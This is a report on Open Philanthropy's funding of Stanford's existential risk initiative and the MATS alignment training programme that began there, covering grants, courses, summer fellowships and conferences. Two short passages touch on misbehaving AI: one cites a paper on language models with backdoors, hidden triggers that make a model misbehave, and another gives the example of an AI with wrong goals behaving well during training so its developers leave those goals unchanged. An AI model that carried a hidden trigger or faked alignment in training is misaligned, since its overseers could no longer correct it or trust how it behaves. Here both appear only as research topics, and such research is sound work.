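# Open Philanthropy's grants to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative

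## How SERI began and what Open Philanthropy paid

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) is a programme at Stanford University in which faculty and students work on threats to human survival. It grew out of an undergraduate course called "Preventing Human Extinction" and started in May 2020 within the university's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC). Most of its early money came from Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, which recommended about $2.37 million for SERI's courses, student fellowships and events between December 2019 and June 2022. MATS, a training programme for AI researchers that began at SERI, received even larger grants.

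An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin to humanity's prospects. Gilgallon (2021) defined it similarly in *FLI June 2021 Newsletter*, written for the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, and added that work on such risks got remarkably little money for its importance. Global catastrophic risk is a wider category that covers any very large worldwide harm, whether or not humanity could recover. SERI has the first term in its name and Open Philanthropy used the second on its grant pages, but at Stanford the two meant much the same. The Stanford Daily, in *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020), described global catastrophic risks as ones that could destroy civilisation or drive the species extinct. The course did not treat COVID-19 as one, though it ran that spring during the pandemic. Stephen Luby, one of its two teachers, had in mind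 disasters in which humanity loses its science and art, with "no hope of recovery".

Open Philanthropy's spending at Stanford was for field-building, which means increasing the number and skill of people working on a problem rather than funding particular research. Open Philanthropy investigates and recommends grants, and Good Ventures, a foundation, lists the same grants in its own database. Dustin Moskovitz co-founded both, according to the *Coefficient Giving* entry on Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving and says it has made more than $4 billion in grants since 2014, so SERI was a small part of its budget.

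### From a course to an initiative

Luby is a professor of medicine and an epidemiologist who once worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Paul Edwards, the other teacher, had worked on climate change for thirty years, and before that had studied the role of computers in nuclear war. Stanford had just hired Edwards, who was still in Ann Arbor, when Luby wrote to ask whether he wanted to teach a course on preventing human extinction. Edwards had never met Luby and "knew nothing about him", he told The Stanford Daily, but he said yes immediately. They first taught the course in spring 2019, and it had about 100 students in its second year.

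The interest surprised Luby and attracted people from outside the course. He said that Open Philanthropy contacted him, and so did someone from effective altruism, "maybe Kuhan". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and act on the ways of doing the most good. Kuhan Jeyapragasan, then finishing a master's degree, was president of its Stanford student group. The two approaches appear to have been separate, since the newspaper updated its article two days later to say that Jeyapragasan had not linked the professors to Open Philanthropy's money.

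Open Philanthropy recommended the first grant, $250,000 to Stanford, in December 2019, five months before SERI launched. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Global Catastrophic Risk Education* names Luby, Edwards and their course, and mentions plans for student research and a speaker series. Both professors were fellows at CISAC, which Open Philanthropy had funded before. In May 2020, SERI announced a speaker series and summer research projects. It offered stipends of $7,500 for between 10 and 20 undergraduate projects, funded by Open Philanthropy, for a total of $75,000 to $150,000 in the first summer. Jeyapragasan described scores of detailed applications, and accepting them all would have cost millions.

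SERI launched on 15 May 2020, according to *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, an entry on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site. CISAC, Stanford Global Health, Stanford's effective altruism group, and the university's Science, Technology and Society programme set it up together. Luby and Edwards led SERI jointly, and Edwards also directed that programme at the time.

Edwards, one of SERI's two directors, had no tenured post at Stanford, and grants and gifts supported his work. This is according to *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, a recommendation to donors by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving. Founders Pledge thought $100,000 a year would cover part of his salary. Open Philanthropy's next and largest grant was partly for "faculty support," but how much of it went to Edwards is not public.

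Students did much of the organising. Jeyapragasan helped design SERI and led some of the work on the first summer programme. He posted the calls for the 2021 conference and the 2021 summer internship on the EA Forum. Sage Bergerson announced the 2022 summer fellowship, and Elizabeth Cooper announced the 2023 conference.

### The grants

These are the grants Open Philanthropy recommended for SERI's own work up to mid-2022, excluding the money for MATS.

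| Date | Amount | Recipient | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | $250,000 | Stanford University | Student education about global catastrophic risks, including student research and a speaker series |
| January 2021 | $1,500,000 over two years | SERI, at Stanford | Student education: fellowships, research, career development, speakers and faculty support |
| March or May 2021 | $210,000 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) | Stipends for SERI's summer research fellows |
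| Probably spring 2021 | $9,931 | SERI, at Stanford | Repayment for copies of *The Precipice* for conference attendees |
| June 2022 | $400,000 | BERI | SERI's summer fellowship programme |
| **Total** | **$2,369,931** | | |

The January 2021 grant makes up 63% of the total. Open Philanthropy described it as a way for Luby and Edwards to expand what they were already doing, and its list of activities is longer than in 2019, with fellowships, career development and faculty support added. Good Ventures' *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative — Global Catastrophic Risk Education* names SERI itself as the recipient. A programme inside a university centre is usually not a separate legal entity, so Stanford most likely received the money. Another funder lists Stanford University as the receiving charity for its own grants to SERI.

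Sources give different dates for the $210,000 grant. Open Philanthropy called it "our March 2021 support" in *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI Summer Fellowships (2022)*, while Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI Summer Fellowship* gives May 2021. One may be the date of the decision and the other the date of payment, but the grant was for the same summer either way.

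SERI gave people who attended its conference copies of *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's 2020 book on existential risk. Open Philanthropy recommended "up to $24,000" to reimburse SERI for the books, but Good Ventures lists $9,931, which appears to be the amount paid, with $24,000 as the maximum. Counting $24,000 instead of $9,931 gives a total of $2.384 million. The date in the table is inferred from the date of the conference, which took place on 17 and 18 April 2021.

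Open Philanthropy later made a gift of $630,000. Unlike the others, it was for general support and came with no list of activities. Open Philanthropy described it as following the January 2021 grant. Its date is usually reported as November 2023, but this is unconfirmed. The gift brings the total for SERI's own work to almost exactly $3 million.

### Paying through BERI

About a quarter of the $2.37 million ($610,000) went to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), an independent nonprofit that is not part of SERI or any university. Andrew Critch created it to support existential risk researchers with administration, technical help and expert advice. EA Funds' *March 2017* (2017), the write-up of an early grant to BERI, explains that BERI stayed outside any university so that it could help several groups at once and move faster than a university could.

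Open Philanthropy made the same point years later about another BERI grant, $70,000 in October 2023 for its university collaboration programme. It wrote of services that would be "difficult or impossible to obtain through normal university channels", in a text reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — University Collaboration Program*.

Open Philanthropy's grant texts do not explain why it funded SERI's summer fellowships through BERI, but it may have done so because a small nonprofit can pay fellows more easily than a university can. A summer programme has to pay a few dozen people for a few weeks, on a fixed date. SERI took applicants from all over the world, so many of its fellows would not have been Stanford students, and a university is not set up to send stipends quickly to people it neither employs nor teaches. This is a guess, but it fits where the money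 went. Open Philanthropy gave its general funding in 2019 and January 2021 to Stanford, and both grants for the summer fellowships to BERI.

Other funders made the same switch, sending their money for SERI to Stanford in 2020 and to BERI in 2021. BERI also had similar arrangements with existential risk centres at Oxford and Cambridge.

### The reasons Open Philanthropy gave

Open Philanthropy published very little argument for these grants. Each grant text is two to four sentences long and covers who would get the money, what they planned to do with it and which area of Open Philanthropy's work it belonged to. None contains an estimate of how many students might change career, or a comparison with other uses of the money. Claire Zabel was the grant investigator, the staff member responsible for looking into a grant, for all the grants up to the book grant. According to a note on the pages,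 she reviewed the text but did not write it, and the recipient's staff also reviewed it. The texts are therefore a poor guide to whatever case Zabel made internally.

Open Philanthropy's stated purpose changed over time. In 2019 and 2021 it was "student education about global catastrophic risks". By June 2022 Open Philanthropy was paying to match "promising students with mentors in the field of existential risk reduction". The $630,000 gift belonged to a focus area called growing and empowering the community of people who work on reducing catastrophic risk. A grant of $509,543 in March 2022 to a summer research programme in Cambridge, England, came with a broader statement of purpose that was explicitly about field-building. Longterm Wiki's *Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative — Summer Research Program* reproduces the text, in which Open Philanthropy wrote that it had invited proposals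 for outreach that would enlarge "the community of people motivated to improve the long-term future". Field-building may well have been the aim from the start, since paying for education is one way of recruiting, but the 2019 page on its own reads as support for a popular course.

Founders Pledge made a much fuller case, which may reflect Open Philanthropy's thinking. It called Open Philanthropy its research partner, wrote that Open Philanthropy recommended SERI as a promising funding opportunity, and said its own recommendation drew on Open Philanthropy's background research. Its central argument was the "talent pipeline". Few organisations work on existential risk, and some of the students who encounter the subject at Stanford might become leading scholars or policymakers in it. Founders Pledge also argued that Stanford and CISAC lend SERI credibility and help it attract prominent speakers,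 and that a donor could have an outsized effect on SERI's development because it was so young.

Another argument was that doctoral students who want to work on applied problems such as existential risk often put it off because their disciplines regard such work as less demanding, and that a prestigious postdoctoral post at Stanford might change some minds. CISAC wanted about $100,000 a year to fund the post.

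The main weakness in the case for SERI is that its effects are hard to measure, as Founders Pledge admitted. An undergraduate who takes up existential risk may not be able to do much about it for many years, and by then SERI will be one of several influences. Founders Pledge called it "plausible" that SERI could turn students towards careers in the field, and no one could have claimed much more about a programme roughly a year old. Open Philanthropy committed most of its SERI funding at that same early stage.

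### The other funders

The EA Forum entry gives the commonly cited funding figures as of June 2022, which are $125,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $60,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund. The $125,000 figure is too low.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which describes itself as a "virtual fund", collects and evaluates applications so that donors can decide where to give. The $125,000 came from its round in the second half of 2020. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) lists $69,000 of it from Jaan Tallinn and $56,000 from Jed McCaleb. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists another $347,000 from the next round for a "BERI-SERI Collaboration", nearly all of it from Tallinn. The two rounds total $472,000, almost four times the usual figure of $125,000. These amounts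 are recommendations, and the fund warned that some might fall through.

The fund's method produces grant amounts without written reasons. Six recommenders each estimate the value of giving each applicant each additional dollar, the donors say how much they want to defer to each recommender, and a spreadsheet calculates the grants. The method is designed to favour applicants that at least one recommender is excited about over those that everyone mildly likes, although any recommender can veto the group's endorsement. SERI's $472,000 therefore shows that at least one recommender rated it highly and none objected strongly enough to block it.

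The Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations for work on the long-run future, does publish reasons for its grants. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) lists 27 grants, including $60,000 to SERI, through BERI, for general support. Ozzie Gooen, a guest manager of the fund, discussed SERI while explaining a different grant, to a summer programme for students in Switzerland. He thought a similar programme run by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, was "quite good and smaller than ideal". It was not running in 2021, and he expected SERI's version to turn out about as well. Research from such summer projects often did not seem directly useful to him, but it hinted at more useful work later.

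Gooen also described a problem with general grants to sizable organisations. A $4 million project could easily take more than 60 hours to evaluate, even if it asked the fund for only $20,000, and a small contribution gives the fund little influence over the organisation. SERI's $60,000 grant was somewhat similar, since it came a few months after $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy.

The two funds' known contributions total $532,000, so Open Philanthropy provided a little over four-fifths of the money up to June 2022. The funds were not very independent of Open Philanthropy or of each other, so their grants are weak confirmation that SERI was a good bet. Asya Bergal, who chaired the Long-Term Future Fund, worked at Open Philanthropy. Oliver Habryka was on her team and was also a recommender in both of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds. That fund had started in 2019 with about $2 million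 from BERI, which had received the money from Tallinn.

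## The courses, summer fellowships and conferences

### The courses

Luby and Edwards first taught "Preventing Human Extinction" under the course number THINK 65. In 2020, about 100 students took the course and studied the risks of nuclear war, climate change, uncontrollable artificial intelligence, and natural or artificial plague. Luby considered human-caused extinction a possibility new in his lifetime, since people had no way to destroy civilisation before they built nuclear arsenals. According to The Stanford Daily, the course also compared COVID-19 to the bubonic plague, which shut down the Silk Road and emptied whole European cities, and to the Old World epidemics that ravaged the Americas.

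According to a message to donors that Founders Pledge published, many students arrived so aware of these dangers that they risked being "paralyzed by hopelessness", but they responded with energy when the class analysed the risks clearly and looked for solutions. This is the teachers' own impression, and they were raising money at the time.

The two professors still teach the course, now called COLLEGE 107, in the spring quarter. SERI's *Courses* describes a class in which students read apocalyptic fiction as well as academic work and consider how humans could go extinct, or nearly so, within the next 100 years. Much of the class is about the psychological, political and economic reasons people fail to prevent such disasters even when they could.

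SERI had wanted to teach more than this from early on. Around 2021 it hoped to add courses on synthetic biology and on AI, and the postdoctoral fellow that CISAC wanted to hire was to teach one or two undergraduate courses a year. The AI half of that plan came about. Max Lamparth, a postdoctoral fellow at SERI, has taught two courses:

- "Introduction to AI Safety" asks why it is hard to make AI systems reliable, and covers research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and robustness (keeping a model dependable in unfamiliar conditions). Students have weekly quizzes and group discussions, and do not need to know machine learning beforehand.
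- "Introduction to AI Governance" covers rules for AI inside organisations, within countries and between them. It also examines how far those rules depend on technical measures, and whether today's technology can supply them.

Anna Ferl teaches a third AI course, on who or what has agency when people work with machines. It draws on the social study of technology. Three of the four courses that SERI's own people teach are about AI. For biosecurity and nuclear strategy, SERI recommends courses by other Stanford faculty.

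SERI also ran reading groups in its early years. One read *The Precipice*, another introduced students to AI safety, and a third covered the social sciences. SERI ran a fourth, on biosecurity, jointly with Cambridge University.

### How the summer fellowship works

A fellow works full-time for a summer on one research project with a mentor. In 2020, applicants had to find a mentor and write a proposal before they could apply, and climate change was the most popular subject. The Stanford Daily put the cost of accepting everyone in the millions, which seems inconsistent with the "scores" of applications Jeyapragasan described. $2 million would have paid for about 267 projects at $7,500 each.

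SERI told applicants in some detail what it wanted. SERI's *Suggestions for Generating a Project Proposal for SERI's Summer Research Program*, probably written for the 2021 round, asked for a proposal of under 500 words with four parts:

- a research question
- a method for answering it
- an argument that the answer would reduce the risk of a global catastrophe
- the applicant's main doubts about the project

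The third part was the hardest to satisfy. A project could be about nuclear war or climate change and still do nothing to prevent the worst outcomes, so SERI asked applicants to think about who would use their findings, for what decisions, and how the findings would reach them. It also gave examples of good and bad proposals. A question about the worst that could result from solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight away to cool the planet) was within its scope, but one about climate change and health in California was not. Building simple mathematical models of how crises escalate would fit into ten weeks, but working out which government policies would best reduce the risk of pandemics, or how humanity should govern all of AI, was too much for one summer.

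These are sensible rules for a beginner, and they show what kind of research to expect from a ten-week programme. SERI preferred focused work on narrow questions to a shallow survey of a problem that already had experts.

During the summer, fellows get weekly advice from their mentor, who can be a professor, a postdoctoral researcher or someone from industry. They also attend speaker events, discussion groups and social events, because SERI wants them to become a community of researchers as well as finish a project. According to CISAC, fellows in the 2026 round had desks in Encina Hall at Stanford, attended weekly seminars with researchers in the field, and had to produce a poster and a presentation at the end.

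### From Stanford to the world and back

The basic design has changed little since 2020, but the people who could apply have changed a great deal.

| Year | Who could apply | Format | Size and pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Stanford undergraduates | Full-time | 10 to 20 projects planned, at $7,500 each |
| 2021 | Students and junior researchers worldwide | Ten weeks, online | About 70 people, stipend unclear |
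| 2022 | Anyone, but international applicants only remotely | Ten weeks, in Berkeley | Paid, amount not announced |
| 2025 | Stanford students | Ten weeks | Funded, amount not announced |
| 2026 | Stanford undergraduates and master's students | Ten weeks, on campus | $8,000 each |

The 2021 expansion had two causes. The pandemic had already moved everything online, so a student in another country could take part as easily as one in California. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford was also not running its own summer fellowship that year, and its staff offered to help with SERI's. In his call for applications, *Summer Research Internship* (2021), Jeyapragasan said he was advertising the programme on the EA Forum because there was a shortage of openings for junior researchers. The organisers reckoned that SERI ran a large majority of the world's internships on existential risk that summer,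 partly because Oxford's was not running.

It is not clear how SERI paid for 70 people. Open Philanthropy gave $210,000 for the stipends, which comes to $3,000 a person, or $300 a week, if split among all 70. SERI had offered $7,500 in 2020, and paying all 70 at that rate would have cost $525,000, which is $315,000 more than the grant. Open Philanthropy may have had a much smaller programme in mind, since the grant would have paid exactly 28 people at the 2020 rate. But $210,000 also divides evenly by 70, so the amount doesn't show how many people the grant was meant to cover.

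SERI had other money it could have used. Student fellowships were among the purposes of Open Philanthropy's $1.5 million grant from that January. EA Funds expected its $60,000 to cover stipends and support for researchers, as well as seed grants for graduate students, a spring conference and future courses. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had also recommended money for SERI. Together these could easily have covered the gap. Some fellows may also have worked part-time, had their own funding or received less because they lived somewhere cheaper. It seems most likely that SERI drew on several grants, since $300 a week is very little for full-time research, but there is no public breakdown of who received what.

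In 2022 SERI moved the programme to Berkeley and ran it in person from June to August. Bergerson's announcement, *Launching the SERI Summer Research Fellowship* (2022), offered places in AI safety, biosecurity, nuclear risk, climate change and field-building. SERI could not help with visas, so applicants from abroad could only join a remote version. Open Philanthropy gave $400,000 that June, enough for 53 stipends at the 2020 rate if none of it went on housing or office space.

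By 2025 the fellowship was open only to Stanford students, as it had been at the start. SERI's *SERI Summer Fellowship* says this is "currently" the case, so SERI may have meant to widen eligibility again, but the 2026 round had the same restriction. The 2026 stipend of $8,000 was 7% higher than in 2020, but prices rose by much more, so fellows received less in real terms.

SERI still seems to have enough applicants after going back to one university. CISAC's listing for the 2026 round showed 164 active applications, although some may have been unfinished. If SERI took 20 fellows, the most it planned for in 2020, about one applicant in eight would get a place.

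### What the fellows produced

Projects from the first summer included a study of the "nuclear hotline", the direct line between governments for use in a crisis, and a forecast of how quickly AI might "take off", or go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The 2021 programme was several times larger and has a fuller public record. SERI's *Summer 2021 Undergraduate Research Fellowship* features nine projects, and the EA Forum has other work that appears to come from the same summer.

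One of the nine, "Self-Enforcing Treaties Reduce Risk from Technology Races", is about competition between countries or companies to build a dangerous technology first. Each competitor is tempted to skimp on safety because being careful may mean losing. A treaty could stop this, but no world government exists to punish a country that breaks it. A self-enforcing treaty needs no outside enforcer because each side does better by keeping it than by breaking it.

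Suppose two countries have a treaty to be careful rather than race. Each gains 3 points a year while both are careful and 1 point a year while both race. A country that races while the other is careful gets 5 points, but only for one year, because the other then starts racing too. Over three years, a country earns 9 points if both keep the treaty, but only 7 if it breaks the treaty in the first year. The treaty holds as long as both countries expect to go on dealing with each other and can tell when the other cheats. The second condition is more likely to fail when the technology is software.

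Another of the nine, "Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning: Suboptimal Demonstrations and Alternative Solution Concepts", is more technical. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer gives an AI system a reward to pursue and the system learns how to behave. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system watches someone's behaviour and infers what that person is trying to achieve. The method matters for AI safety because people find it hard to write down everything they want.

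The project's title refers to two difficulties. The first is that people make mistakes, and a system that assumes they act perfectly will treat those mistakes as goals. If a chess player blunders away a queen, the system might conclude that the player wanted to lose it. The second is that when several people act at once, each person's choice depends on what they expect the others to do. To infer their goals, the system needs an assumption about how such situations turn out, which game theorists call a solution concept. The usual one is the Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own choice. People often do not reason that carefully, so a researcher might look for alternatives.

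"Transformative AI and Compute" is a series of posts about compute, the processing power that AI developers use to train and run their systems. The EA Forum's entry on SERI lists a summary and four parts, published between late September and late November 2021. The first part explains what compute is, and the second forecasts it. The third covers governance, or how governments or others might use control over compute to steer AI, and the fourth sets out research questions and ways of measuring compute. The series very likely came out of the 2021 fellowship, given its dates and its place among SERI's work, although SERI did not include it in its nine.

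The same goes for "Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance", an October 2021 post that applies the history of spying on nuclear weapons programmes to AI. Theft matters to anyone who hopes a careful developer can stay ahead of a reckless one, because a stolen design can wipe out the lead.

Some of the projects covered subjects other than AI. One featured project looked at balanced diets for a world in which smoke from a nuclear war, or something else, had blocked much of the sunlight and ruined ordinary harvests, the kind of worst case SERI asked applicants to consider. Another was about "novel ecosystems" and how to manage them. That subject seems much further from human extinction, so SERI may have applied its criteria loosely.

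The nine featured projects are about an eighth of what 70 fellows could have produced, and SERI chose them, so they are probably better than average. They show that some students finished substantial work, but they are weaker evidence about the fellowship's main purpose, which was to get people into the field. The best source on that is a 2022 survey of fellows.

### The conferences

SERI held its first conference on 17 and 18 April 2021. It was online and free, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 people from over 50 countries. The speakers included Toby Ord, the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Paul Christiano, and Rose Gottemoeller, a former Deputy Secretary General of NATO who negotiated New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia.

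Much of the event was for making introductions. SERI's invitation, *Apply to the Stanford Existential Risks Conference*, advertised one-to-one networking and chances for mentors to meet students, funders to meet people seeking money, and employers to meet recruits. SERI especially wanted to attract faculty, professionals and students who were highly motivated to work on these risks. It moved the deadline for its summer programme to the Wednesday after the conference, so anyone who became interested over the weekend could still apply.

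The second conference, on 26 and 27 February 2022, was also online and free, but SERI wanted a narrower audience, mainly faculty, graduate students and professionals. It kept some places for undergraduates and others who already knew the subject well. *Stanford Existential Risks Conference*, the announcement, described one speaker, Sam Bankman-Fried, as an "existential risk philanthropist" and the richest person in the world under 30. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed that November, and a jury convicted him of fraud the next year.

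The 2023 conference was much closer to an ordinary academic meeting. It ran from 20 to 22 April at Stanford and online, and more than 40 speakers and panellists were due to present papers in addition to the keynotes. SERI's *Stanford Existential Risks Conference, April 20-22, 2023* gives the theme as how risks interact, since one disaster can make another more likely or more severe. The programme also included debate about the ethics of "radical longtermism", a strong form of the view that our actions' effects on the far future matter most. One of the keynote speakers was Joan Rohlfing, president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an organisation SERI had hoped to work with since SERI's own launch.

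Attending was still free, but people who came in person had to pay for their own travel and lodging, and SERI could not sponsor visas.

SERI held another conference in 2024. As in 2023, proceedings followed, titled *Proceedings of the 2024 SERI Conference*. Since then it has run a one-day symposium each April. The 2025 symposium, on 4 April, was about risks that arise from the interaction between global problems and the policies meant to solve them. CISAC's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium 2025* advertised experts from across the San Francisco Bay Area, a much more local group than in 2021. Up to 180 people could attend in person, and others could watch online.

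The latest symposium, on emerging technologies, took place on 3 April 2026. Russell opened the day and Gottemoeller was on the next panel, five years after both had spoken at the first conference. CISAC's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium 2026* lists two sessions on AI (one on geopolitics and one on its effects on society) and two on defending against biological threats. Other sessions covered weapons of mass destruction, energy and the environment, and what the public thinks about such risks. In-person registration filled up before the day. There was a poster session over lunch, and an invitation on the EA Forum, *2026 Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium*, said visitors could see student research there for the first time.

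The conferences and the fellowship both became international in 2021, when everything was online and a group of ambitious students was doing most of the organising. Both have since become mainly Stanford or Bay Area programmes. The end of the pandemic explains some of this, because rooms and visas limit in-person events. A programme that depends on students may also shrink when they graduate.

SERI now does more research of its own than it did at the start. Its work on interacting risks continued after the 2023 conference with a Stanford Cascading Risk Study and a set of extinction scenarios for 2075. Luby Lab's *Existential Risks* lists several papers by Undheim on this theme, including one on 36 ways one risk can set off another. It also lists AI papers by Lamparth and others. One, by Lamparth and Reuel, examines language models with "backdoors", hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.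 Another, by Rivera and colleagues, is about the danger that language models could escalate conflicts if armies and diplomats used them to make decisions.

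## How MATS started at SERI and became independent

Oliver Zhang and Victor Warlop started the ML (machine learning) Alignment Theory Scholars programme, or MATS, at SERI in late 2021. SERI's courses and fellowships covered several subjects including AI, while MATS covered only AI. Its scholars were newcomers who learned to do alignment research from someone already doing it. AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend them to have.

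### The 2021 trial

Zhang and Warlop saw a gap between finishing a reading course on AI safety and working professionally in the field. An effective altruism group in Cambridge, England, ran one such course, AGI Safety Fundamentals. Zhang and Warlop asked its discussion leaders to recommend promising students, and then interviewed those students.

The students they chose did a paid six-week trial at ten hours a week. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, mentored all of them. They worked through his reading list, and then each took an existing piece of alignment research, explained it more clearly and extended it. Most chose posts from the Alignment Forum, a site where researchers publish and discuss alignment research. In December 2021 SERI MATS announced that it would publish 10 to 15 of the results over the next few days, and asked readers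 for comments and votes. Hubinger used the students' posts to decide who would go on to two months of original research on problems from a list he had written.

This was a good test for beginners because they had to understand a piece of research to extend it, but did not yet need an original idea. It also made the programme depend almost entirely on one person's judgement. Five people took part in the pilot, according to Ryan Kidd, who was one of them and now runs MATS. He told the podcast Into AI Safety that it was "pretty informal".

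A reader who asked what "alignment theory" meant was told it was work that tries to "reason about alignment from first principles" rather than run experiments. A theorist might ask whether an AI system with the wrong goals would have a reason to behave well during training, so that its developers would not change those goals, while an experimenter would train a system and see what it did. The organisers offered to discuss why they had chosen theory, but gave no reason in the announcement. They may have chosen it because of Hubinger's interests, since he was the only mentor. Theory also costs little to start, because it needs very little computing power.

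### The cohorts in Berkeley and London

Kidd had just finished a physics doctorate in Australia, where he also ran a student effective altruism group. He visited Berkeley during the pilot and gave the organisers suggestions, and they invited him to help run the next round. Kidd, Warlop and Zhang (2022), in *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*, set out a programme in three stages:

- four weeks of online reading and discussion in June, at ten hours a week
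- a two-week "research sprint" with a mentor in July, to test whether the two suited each other
- eight weeks of full research with that mentor in Berkeley, from late July to mid-September

Scholars got $6,000 for completing the first two stages and $16,000 at the end of the third. The $22,000 total was almost three times what SERI had offered its summer fellows in 2020. The programme also covered scholars' housing, office space and other expenses.

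The organisers explained this design much more fully than they had the trial. They thought the field had no agreed approach yet, so they wanted to support many lines of research that would not all fail for the same reason. They also thought that plenty of people had the talent for alignment research but lacked money, peers or an introduction to a mentor. Mentors' time was the scarcest resource, so each mentor set their own selection questions. For the same reason, SERI MATS would rather risk turning away a strong applicant than admit a weak one.

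The second cohort had about 30 scholars, and its announcement named six mentors. Kidd mostly chose people whose writing had influenced him or who spent time at the Lightcone offices, a shared workspace in Berkeley. He later thought this was an arbitrary way to help decide the future of a field.

The third cohort was larger again. *SERI MATS Program* (Kidd, Warlop and Smith, 2022) named 17 mentors. The program offered six weeks of online training, then eight weeks in Berkeley in January and February 2023. The best scholars could then continue for two more months, possibly in London. The payments were still $6,000 and $16,000, and this time the Long-Term Future Fund had offered to fund them.

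A fourth cohort followed in summer 2023. According to MATS's retrospective that December, 461 people applied, 69 started the training and 60 went on to the research phase, with 15 mentors. Sixteen scholars stayed on for a four-month extension at the London Initiative for Safe AI, a new office that Kidd and his co-director Christian Smith had helped to found.

By then theory was a much smaller part of the programme. About a third of the final projects tested or demonstrated how AI models behave, and a fifth were on interpretability. One reader worried that this work displaced more speculative and neglected ideas. Kidd replied that MATS was now mainly for research on the kind of AI that companies were building, and that it still supported some theoretical work. The name has changed to match, becoming "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars" in 2023, and the letters now stand for "Machine Alignment,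 Transparency & Security".

### What SERI supplied, and the separation

SERI gave MATS its name and its first organisers. Zhang and Warlop had both worked on other SERI programmes, including hackathons and summer research. But SERI does not seem to have been the legal host of MATS, and it did not fund MATS. SERI MATS told applicants in October 2022 that "SERI itself cannot provide any funding", and Open Philanthropy sent none of its known MATS grants to Stanford.

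Other organisations did that work:

- **BERI** received most of the early money, and one of its staff helped with the finances from the first trial onwards.
- **AI Safety Support**, a charity that helps people enter the field, began to receive grants for MATS with the third cohort. It was also paying some scholars' stipends by the winter of 2023–24.
- **Conjecture**, an AI company in London, provided office space and operations support for the London extensions.

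The founders left early. Zhang went to start the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, with the researcher Dan Hendrycks, and Warlop left after helping to run one more programme. Kidd and Smith have led MATS ever since. Neither had founded the original programme, though Smith had studied at Stanford and MATS describes Kidd as having done independent alignment research for SERI. MATS now calls them its co-founders, which may refer to the present charity, but Kidd gave that title to Zhang in his interview.

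MATS separated from SERI in the second half of 2023. In April, SERI MATS (2023) still called itself a joint initiative of SERI and BERI, and in June, Open Philanthropy still named SERI in a grant for the fourth cohort. MATS (2023) had dropped SERI from its name when it took applications for the following winter, due 10 November. In December, it described itself as "formerly SERI MATS".

There is no public explanation for the split. The most likely reason is that SERI had little left to contribute once Zhang and Warlop had gone, since the money, offices and staff all came from elsewhere. The next grants suggest that little changed in practice. Open Philanthropy recommended $2,641,368 to BERI and $732,631 to AI Safety Support for the winter programme. The same two organisations had received the previous grants, but Open Philanthropy now described them as collaborating with each other rather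 than with SERI.

MATS later became a separate legal body and is now a public charity. Open Philanthropy was funding it directly by June 2024, when *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024) recorded a grant of $3,382,029 to the new organisation, MATS Research.

### Open Philanthropy's grants for MATS

Open Philanthropy paid for MATS separately from SERI's other work. These are its grants up to the end of 2022.

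| Date | Amount | Recipient | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | $195,000 | BERI | First programme |
| April 2022 | $1,008,127 | BERI | Second cohort |
| October 2022 | $457,380 | Conjecture | London extension |
| November 2022 | $2,047,268 | BERI | Third cohort |
| November 2022 | $1,538,000 | AI Safety Support | Third cohort |
| **Total** | **$5,245,775** | | |

The total is 2.2 times the $2.37 million Open Philanthropy recommended for SERI's own programmes. Several rows combine more than one grant. Open Philanthropy made three grants for the first programme and three for the second cohort. It updated the second cohort's amount in January 2023, four months after that cohort finished, so the total may include money it had not committed in April 2022.

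The October 2022 grant to Conjecture was for scholars who had already started in Berkeley. Open Philanthropy did not say which cohort they were in, but it must have been the second, because the third had not yet begun.

Three more grants in 2023 still named SERI:

- $245,000 to Conjecture for the third cohort's London extension. Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)* (2023) dates it to April.
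- $428,942 to BERI for the fourth cohort. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS 4.0* (2023) dates it to June.
- $1,240,840 to AI Safety Support, also for the fourth cohort and probably also in June. Open Philanthropy made this as three grants.

These add $1,914,782, for a total of about $7.16 million while MATS carried SERI's name.

Kidd attributes the growth to his having tried to work out how Open Philanthropy made its funding decisions and then build a better version of that process. MATS set up a committee of the experts Open Philanthropy would have consulted, and used their advice to choose mentors. Open Philanthropy liked the system and gave more money over time. His interviewer saw it as a warning sign that MATS would choose mentors according to what brings in funding. Kidd rejected that description, and said that MATS had not consulted Open Philanthropy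 about its choice of mentors for at least two and a half years. He agreed that there had been much more discussion in the early days about which research Open Philanthropy wanted to support. In 2023 he had written that the funders' preferences "somewhat" influenced the choice of mentors.

Open Philanthropy's funding fell from about $3.8 million for the third cohort, including its London extension, to $1.7 million for the fourth. Some of the third cohort's money may have been left over for the fourth, so the real drop could have been smaller. MATS said that a shortage of funds limited the number of scholars in summer 2023. It also paid those scholars $4,800 a month, down from the $8,000 a month it had paid earlier in Berkeley ($16,000 for two months).

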